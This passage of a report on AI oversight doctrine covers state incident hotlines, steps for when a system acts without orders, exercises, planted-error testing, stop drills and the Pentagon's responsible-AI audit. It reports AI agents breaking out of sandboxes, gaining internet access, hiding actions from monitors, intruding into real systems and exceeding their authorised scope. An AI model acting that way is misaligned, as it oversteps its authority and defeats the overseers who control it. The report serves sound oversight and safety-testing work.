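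The experiments are more useful as a list of conditions to test than as a forecast of what an AI adviser would recommend, and the 95% figure should not be used as one. A staff can give its model the same crisis with and without a deadline, and with and without an instruction to win, and repeat each version several times. It can also require every set of options to include a concession. If the advice changes sharply with the wording, commanders should know that before they read the advice.

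### Hotlines and rules of behaviour

Governments already have some procedures for explaining accidents to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. It carried written messages, partly because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or answer too quickly.

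A hotline between states does not help if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A 1971 agreement comes closest to covering a system that acts without orders. It requires the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. It also requires notice if warning systems detect unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. These duties are clear, but most actions by AI systems would fall well below the threshold for notification.

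The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 deals with smaller dangers. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The agreement bars ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and requires them to use agreed signals to show what they intend to do. The navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés and meet every year to review incidents. Most accounts credit the agreement with making serious incidents rarer, although relations between the two countries were also improving when they signed it.

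This approach suits uncrewed vessels and aircraft well. A ship's captain can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance without knowing who or what is steering it, so the two sides would not have to inspect each other's software. The approach would be much harder to apply to AI agents on computer networks, where an intruder may look the same whether it is spying, preparing an attack or there by mistake.

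### The American and Chinese agreements

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the official American wording is narrower and would allow AI in the warning systems and analysis that leaders rely on. The statement contains no means of verification, but it is still useful because it gives officers in both countries a public rule to cite if someone proposes automating a launch decision.

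Earlier talks that year in Switzerland had gone badly. Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. The Los Angeles Times reported that interest in an emergency channel revived in May 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government confirmed it the next day and called it a channel for "AI incidents", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Both governments also promised a separate exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI by or in November. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology publication InfoCom, notes that the announcement did not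 specify when the channel would open, which incidents would qualify or what information the two sides would share.

The channel does not seem to have opened since. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, in remarks reported on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The following day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as under development. There is no public sign that either government has used it.

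Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about what should trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The lower threshold would bring many more messages but give warning before anyone was hurt. Technical staff could exchange routine reports, while leaders hear only about serious harm or anything that touches nuclear command systems.

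Triolo also notes that each government would first need AI companies in its own country to report serious incidents to it. A government cannot use a hotline to warn another about an incident it does not know about. Getting companies to report may be harder than setting up the hotline. OpenAI, for example, was slow to report the Medicare breach.

### When a system has acted without orders

A commander whose system has acted without orders needs a procedure that works before anyone understands why it acted. The time limits below are suggestions for a system that could provoke a quick reply, and an exercise might show that they should be shorter.

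1. **Confirm.** Check with a sensor or record outside the system that the action took place, and ask whether anyone ordered it. If the answer is still unclear after two minutes, treat the action as unauthorised.
2. **Halt.** Stop that system and any others running the same software, since they may do the same thing. Switch air defences to a mode in which a person must approve each launch, because turning them off completely could leave the force exposed.
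3. **Report upwards.** Within five minutes, tell the officer who can reach the political leadership what happened, what has stopped and what nobody knows yet.
4. **Tell the other side.** Use the fastest channel that somebody will answer. Leaders should approve a short form of words beforehand so that a duty officer has to add only the place, the time and the type of system.
5. **Preserve the records.** Copy the logs, sensor data, instructions and software version before anyone restarts or repairs the system, because a repair can erase them.

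The steps overlap. One person should begin copying records while another reports, and the system should be halted without waiting if it might act again within those two minutes.

A government may have serious reasons not to tell the other side that an AI system's action was unintended. The message may reveal that a weapon is faulty and help an enemy work out how to provoke it. It may draw attention to an intrusion that nobody had noticed. If the government's first explanation is wrong and it has to issue a correction, it will be harder to believe next time. The other side may not believe the message at all, because a deliberate attacker would also claim that the first strike was an accident. An admission can also lead to demands for compensation.

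Most of these are reasons to keep the message short. It can state that nobody ordered the action and that the system has stopped, without describing the fault. Actions the other side can observe, such as grounding the remaining drones or turning ships back, make the claim more believable because a real attacker would lose something by taking them.

The argument for silence is strongest when the other side has not noticed the action and has suffered no harm. Leaders might then reasonably take a day to establish the facts, but they should set a deadline for deciding and record their reasons. If the other side has probably seen the action and could respond before it knows the cause, leaders should send the message at once. India's two days of silence did not lead to war, but counting on the same restraint during a crisis would be reckless.

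A civilian operator can also escalate a conflict between states. Suppose the invented electricity company shares a power cable with a neighbouring country, and one of its agents traces a fault across the border and tries several passwords on the neighbour's control system. At a tense moment, the neighbour's government could mistake this for preparation for an attack on its electricity supply. The company has no access to a hotline. It should stop the agent, save the logs and, within the hour, telephone both the neighbour's control room and its own national cybersecurity agency. Engineers in the two control rooms already speak to each other about the cable, so the neighbour's engineers are more likely to believe the explanation. The agency can pass it on to the foreign ministry before the neighbour's government has to guess what happened.

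## Testing the procedures and revising them when the system changes

A procedure like that phone call can fail the first time anyone needs it, because the number is out of date or the engineer on duty has never practised. Trials of the agents test only the software, so they would not reveal this. Oversight also depends on people, screens, telephones and shift patterns, so a deployer has to test all of these together before relying on them.

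### Exercises with the real staff

The easiest test to run is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident while an organiser reveals it step by step. It takes an afternoon and is good at finding gaps in the rules, such as two managers who each think the other can lift a stop. It does not test attention well, because everyone at the table knows something is about to go wrong.

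A live exercise comes closer to real conditions. The people who will be on duty should take part, including the night shift, with their usual screens and permissions. The organiser should keep the script secret, since Aegis crews in sea trials were able to guess when simulated attacks would come and from where.

SANS, which trains security staff, relays Rob T. Lee's suggestion to run tabletop exercises with AI models without guardrails, so that a team sees what an intrusion at machine speed looks like on its own network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were noisy because nobody had told them to be stealthy, so a team should also rehearse for an intruder that leaves only a few odd log entries.

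Technical barriers need testing too. Before OpenAI resumed training its most capable models in October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired what they found. It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that are harder to exploit may still exist.

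Outside reviewers may find flaws that a company's own testers miss. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A deployer should let whoever finds a flaw test the repair.

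### Planting errors to measure the detection rate

The deployer can measure the detection rate by planting known errors in its supervisors' normal work as well as in exercises. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. At the invented electricity company, an organiser could write 50 faulty requests that appear to come from the agents. A separate program would have to block any that a reviewer approved, or the test could cause a real outage.

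If the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, their measured detection rate is 60%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If 20 of the day's 1,440 real requests would do serious harm, the reviewers would let through about 11 of them at a 46% detection rate and about 6 at 72%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 370 planted errors. If the company planted one for every 50 real requests, it would need 13 days to reach that number.

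The company should also record which kinds of error its reviewers miss. If they catch 30 of 50 faulty requests, for example, they might be catching 28 of the 30 that name the wrong server but only 2 of the 20 that leave out a necessary backup. In that case, adding a line about backups to the request form would probably help more than adding staff.

Reviewers who see a planted error every few minutes will look harder than usual, so planted errors should be fairly rare. Staff should know that the company plants them, but not when. Managers should not punish individuals for missing them, because frightened reviewers will refuse anything doubtful. Counting the requests that reviewers wrongly refuse will show whether this is happening.

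Planted errors can only represent mistakes that somebody has thought of. The organiser can copy real mistakes from the agents' trials and ask people who did not design the system to invent others. Even so, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of unexpected errors than of planted ones.

### Drills for stopping and escalating

In an unannounced stop drill, an organiser picks a random time and gives the person on duty a reason to stop an agent. The clock should run from the alarm until the agent's last action, because an agent may keep working after someone presses the button. The invented company's 12 agents together take four actions a minute, so a full stop that takes nine minutes allows 36 more actions. The organiser should also check that the cancelled passwords no longer work and that technicians can take over the agents' urgent repairs.

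A drill can itself cause an outage, so the company should start with an announced drill on a copy of its network, then stop one live agent at a quiet hour. It should try an unannounced stop of all 12 agents only after the smaller drills have worked. Someone senior should be ready to call off the drill if a real fault occurs.

To test escalation, the organiser sends an alarm and records how long the responsible person takes to reply. In some drills the shift manager should deliberately not answer, so that the company learns whether the alarm reaches the on-call engineer. Even if all 20 people tested answer in time, the true share of late or missed answers could still be as high as 14%. A few night-time tests are still useful for finding gross failures. One test email could have warned Services Australia that a message sent at 2:42 a.m. might wait almost 36 hours.

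### What happened when the Army retrained Patriot crews

The Army's attempt to improve Patriot after the shootdowns of 2003 is an example of how much of a recommendation is carried out. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory reported to Major General Vane in October 2004. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the two main recommendations were to redesign the automation so that operators had effective control and to reconsider how much expertise they needed.

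Hawley deliberately used the word "expertise" to mean the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation, which takes relevant practice, coaching from experts and years on the job. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) separates routine expertise, for when the equipment works as it should, from adaptive expertise, for when it does not.

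The Defense Science Board also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". But Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, warn against simply adding the anomalies of 2003 to an exercise, because later anomalies will differ. Crews have to learn that the computer is usually right but can be wrong, without becoming so suspicious that they ignore it.

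The Army added a control feature called Weapon Safe, which required an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It gave crews the protection they had sought by keeping launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. Hawley was mildly surprised by how much extra training such design changes required, since they also altered tactics and procedures.

Training changed less. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, a Patriot unit prepared to test new software meant to correct many of the problems from the war. Hawley and Mares found that the unit was completing its training events but individuals and crews were not meeting their performance objectives, which a manager who counted only completed events would have missed.

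The laboratory and the Air Defense School then built a demonstration course with separate training equipment, new lessons and expert soldiers as instructors. The course mainly used deliberate practice, or repeated work on particular weaknesses with feedback from an expert. Soldiers from an operational unit took part. Hawley reports that the course worked well and that the soldiers responded well to it, but he gives no figures.

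Afterwards, Patriot units could acquire the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. Becoming even competent takes several years of full-time work, and the Army's personnel system often moved people before then. In 2011, about eight years after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's director of operational testing still judged that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

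Hawley is the main source for both the recommendations and how they were received, and he had an interest in seeing them adopted. The demonstration did not test whether deliberate practice prevents mistaken launches. The Navy's research after the Vincennes incident gives him some support. After more than ten years of work, the Navy concluded that Aegis training should develop adaptive decision-making and include whole crews as well as individuals.

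Equipment was probably easier to adopt because a unit can get it without changing how long people stay in a job. The hypothetical electricity company could make the same mistake by buying its reviewers better screens without giving them shifts of manual repair work to keep up their skills.

### How many trials are enough

A sample of 50 is useful for measuring a detection rate of about 60%, but showing that an agent almost never makes a serious error takes far more trials. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.001, which requires 2,995 trials without a failure.

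Dividing three by the failure rate gives a good approximation. The table also gives the time the invented company's 12 agents would need to take that many actions, at 240 actions an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Equivalent work by 12 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5.2 days |
| 1 in 2.1 million (one a year) | about 6.3 million | 3 years |

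One failure raises the first requirement to about 4,740 trials. The company has run 400. Even with no serious errors, those trials would only show that the serious error rate is below about 1 in 134.

The task is harder than the times in the table suggest. If the company tests the agents on the live network, its customers bear the risk. Testing on a copy of the network is safer but will produce fewer unexpected situations. The trials must also be independent and resemble the real work. The company would learn almost nothing about how the agents handle other faults by repeating one easy restart 2,995 times, and trials run during a quiet summer are poor evidence of how the agents will perform in a winter storm.

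A new model version can void the result because the calculation assumes that p stays the same. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and in that time the company's agents would take 432,000 actions. Even if none of those actions caused a serious error, the company could claim at most that the rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 144,000 actions. If versions keep changing at this pace, the company can never show by testing alone that it should expect only one serious error a year, so it will always need backups, limits and a working stop procedure.

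Some of the earlier evidence is worth keeping, since two versions of a model may behave alike in most respects. But suppliers rarely tell customers enough to judge whether a change affects a particular job. After repeating its trials, the company can give the new version to one agent before the other 11. This would probably reveal a large increase in failed settings changes, but not a small increase in rare, serious errors.

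### What should reopen the doctrine

The company should list in advance the events that require it to review its rules, because almost any single change can seem too minor to justify a meeting.

| Event | What may have changed | What to do before carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Abilities, reliability, kinds of mistake | Repeat the agents' trials, then plant new errors |
| New tool or permission | What an agent can reach or damage | Update the capability record, add a row to the authority table, repeat the stop drill |
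| New setting, such as the control room | Consequences of an error, legal duties | Repeat the trials there and review every row of the authority table |
| More agents per supervisor | Time and attention for each request | Recalculate the workload and measure detection in a busy hour |
| Near miss | An assumption behind a limit or trigger | Find out which safeguard should have worked, and test the repair |

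Moving a system from testing to real use counts as a change of setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The number of agents per supervisor rises when the company buys more agents or when a supervisor resigns.

A near miss is an event that did no harm only because of luck or a last safeguard. Staff can easily dismiss one because nothing broke. When OpenAI retested a model built for long tasks, its new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. "Low severity" may fairly describe the likely damage there, but the same command on a billing server could interrupt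 service. The rules should require staff to judge a near miss by the harm the same action could cause in the systems where their agents work.

The manager who signed a row of the authority table should be responsible for reopening it, and a change affecting that row should not take effect until the manager has signed again. The person who wants the change should not decide whether it matters, so the purchasing and computing departments must tell the manager about planned changes, including updates the supplier announces. After a near miss, any supervisor should be able to demand a review.

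Managers may have their own reasons to keep the agents running, so someone outside their department should compare the log of changes with the signatures every month. When a manager leaves, their duty should pass to a named successor.

### The US audit office's review of the Pentagon

The Pentagon's experience shows what can happen to such duties without enough staff or a fixed schedule. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon puts its principles for responsible AI into practice. According to the review, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides central guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

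GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 AI systems, including some that identify targets and process surveillance. Three did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment. KJZZ reports that six had identified risks in operational use and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding.

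Ten selected projects cannot represent all 378, so they don't show that 30% of military AI will go unmonitored. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Still, somebody has to pay for monitoring and design it into a system, and both are harder once the system is in use.

The division that helps projects apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The council meant to resolve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or how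 often it should meet. Officials from four parts of the department reported difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, so the delay means little. The lack of action on two older recommendations, about who handles AI collaboration and who identifies the department's AI workforce, is more worrying. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that both remained open and that GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on them.

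Hegseth has argued that staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years are unacceptable for military AI. His complaint about slow committees is reasonable, but a council has to meet to make quick decisions. GAO argues that responsible practices speed up adoption because staff trust the systems sooner. This is plausible, though a survey of 10 projects cannot measure the effect.

### What to do when the system is already ahead of the rules

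The main options for a deployer that discovers a doctrine gap are to narrow the system's authority, add supervisors, delay the next deployment or pause the system. Narrowing authority is usually the quickest. A delay prevents the gap from widening but does nothing about agents already in service.

OpenAI combined several of these measures after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes them to the intrusion and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company's plan to hold back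 its largest training run while it used smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the start of that largest run to 28 August.

Other restrictions lasted longer. Many workloads involving Astra or cyber research stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also required closer automated monitoring of its most capable training runs, and this monitoring used roughly 20% extra computing, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports.

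eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the August pause was narrower than the word suggests. Work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune (2026). A narrow pause can be sensible if it covers the activity that caused the trouble, and a company can sustain it for longer than a complete shutdown.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October. Before restarting, the company repaired the flaws its test agents had found and tightened its network restrictions. That is better than restarting on a fixed date, but OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself.

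Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited weeks longer for a new version, which is a modest drawback if the tests were right.

Anthropic took similar steps after finding that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

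In February, however, Anthropic had removed a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The August measures suggest that a company may stop some work without such a pledge, but they were much narrower than a pause in development, so they do not show whether the pledge was needed.

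The main argument against pausing is that competitors may continue. A careful company could lose its influence over the industry to a less careful one, and an army cannot expect its enemy to wait. Pausing also stops the collection of evidence from real use, and may leave customers or staff without a system they depend on.

The argument for pausing is strongest when nobody understands what the system is doing, because it may keep repeating the harm while the people who could explain its behavior are busy containing the latest incident. Stopping a training run or a test mostly causes delay and costs money. The concern about falling behind competitors is also weaker for a two-week pause than for one of several months.

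If the system exceeds a limit and no one can explain why, the deployer should pause it, as in the rule for routing warnings. In other cases, narrowing its authority is usually enough. As soon as a pause starts, the deployer should write down which tests the system must pass before it restarts and who will judge the results, preferably someone who does not benefit from an early restart.

Suppose a supplier's update would let the invented company's agents change passwords. The company could keep the old version or block the new permission, so it would have no reason to stop all 12 agents.

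### A short inspection list

An inspector can learn a good deal in one visit by trying the procedures as well as reading them:

1. Pick an action that an agent took last night, and find the rule that allowed it and the manager who signed that rule.
2. Compare the model version, tools and permissions now in use with those in the capability record.
3. From an agent's account, check that the agent cannot reach a system it must never use.
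4. Ask for the latest detection rate, the number of planted errors behind it and the date of the test.
5. Count the requests each supervisor handled in the busiest hour of the past week.
6. Have the person on duty stop one agent, and time it until the agent's last action.
7. Call the night-time warning number at night.
8. Ask what the last near miss was and what changed afterwards.
9. Find the person who must reopen the rules after an update, and ask when they last did so.
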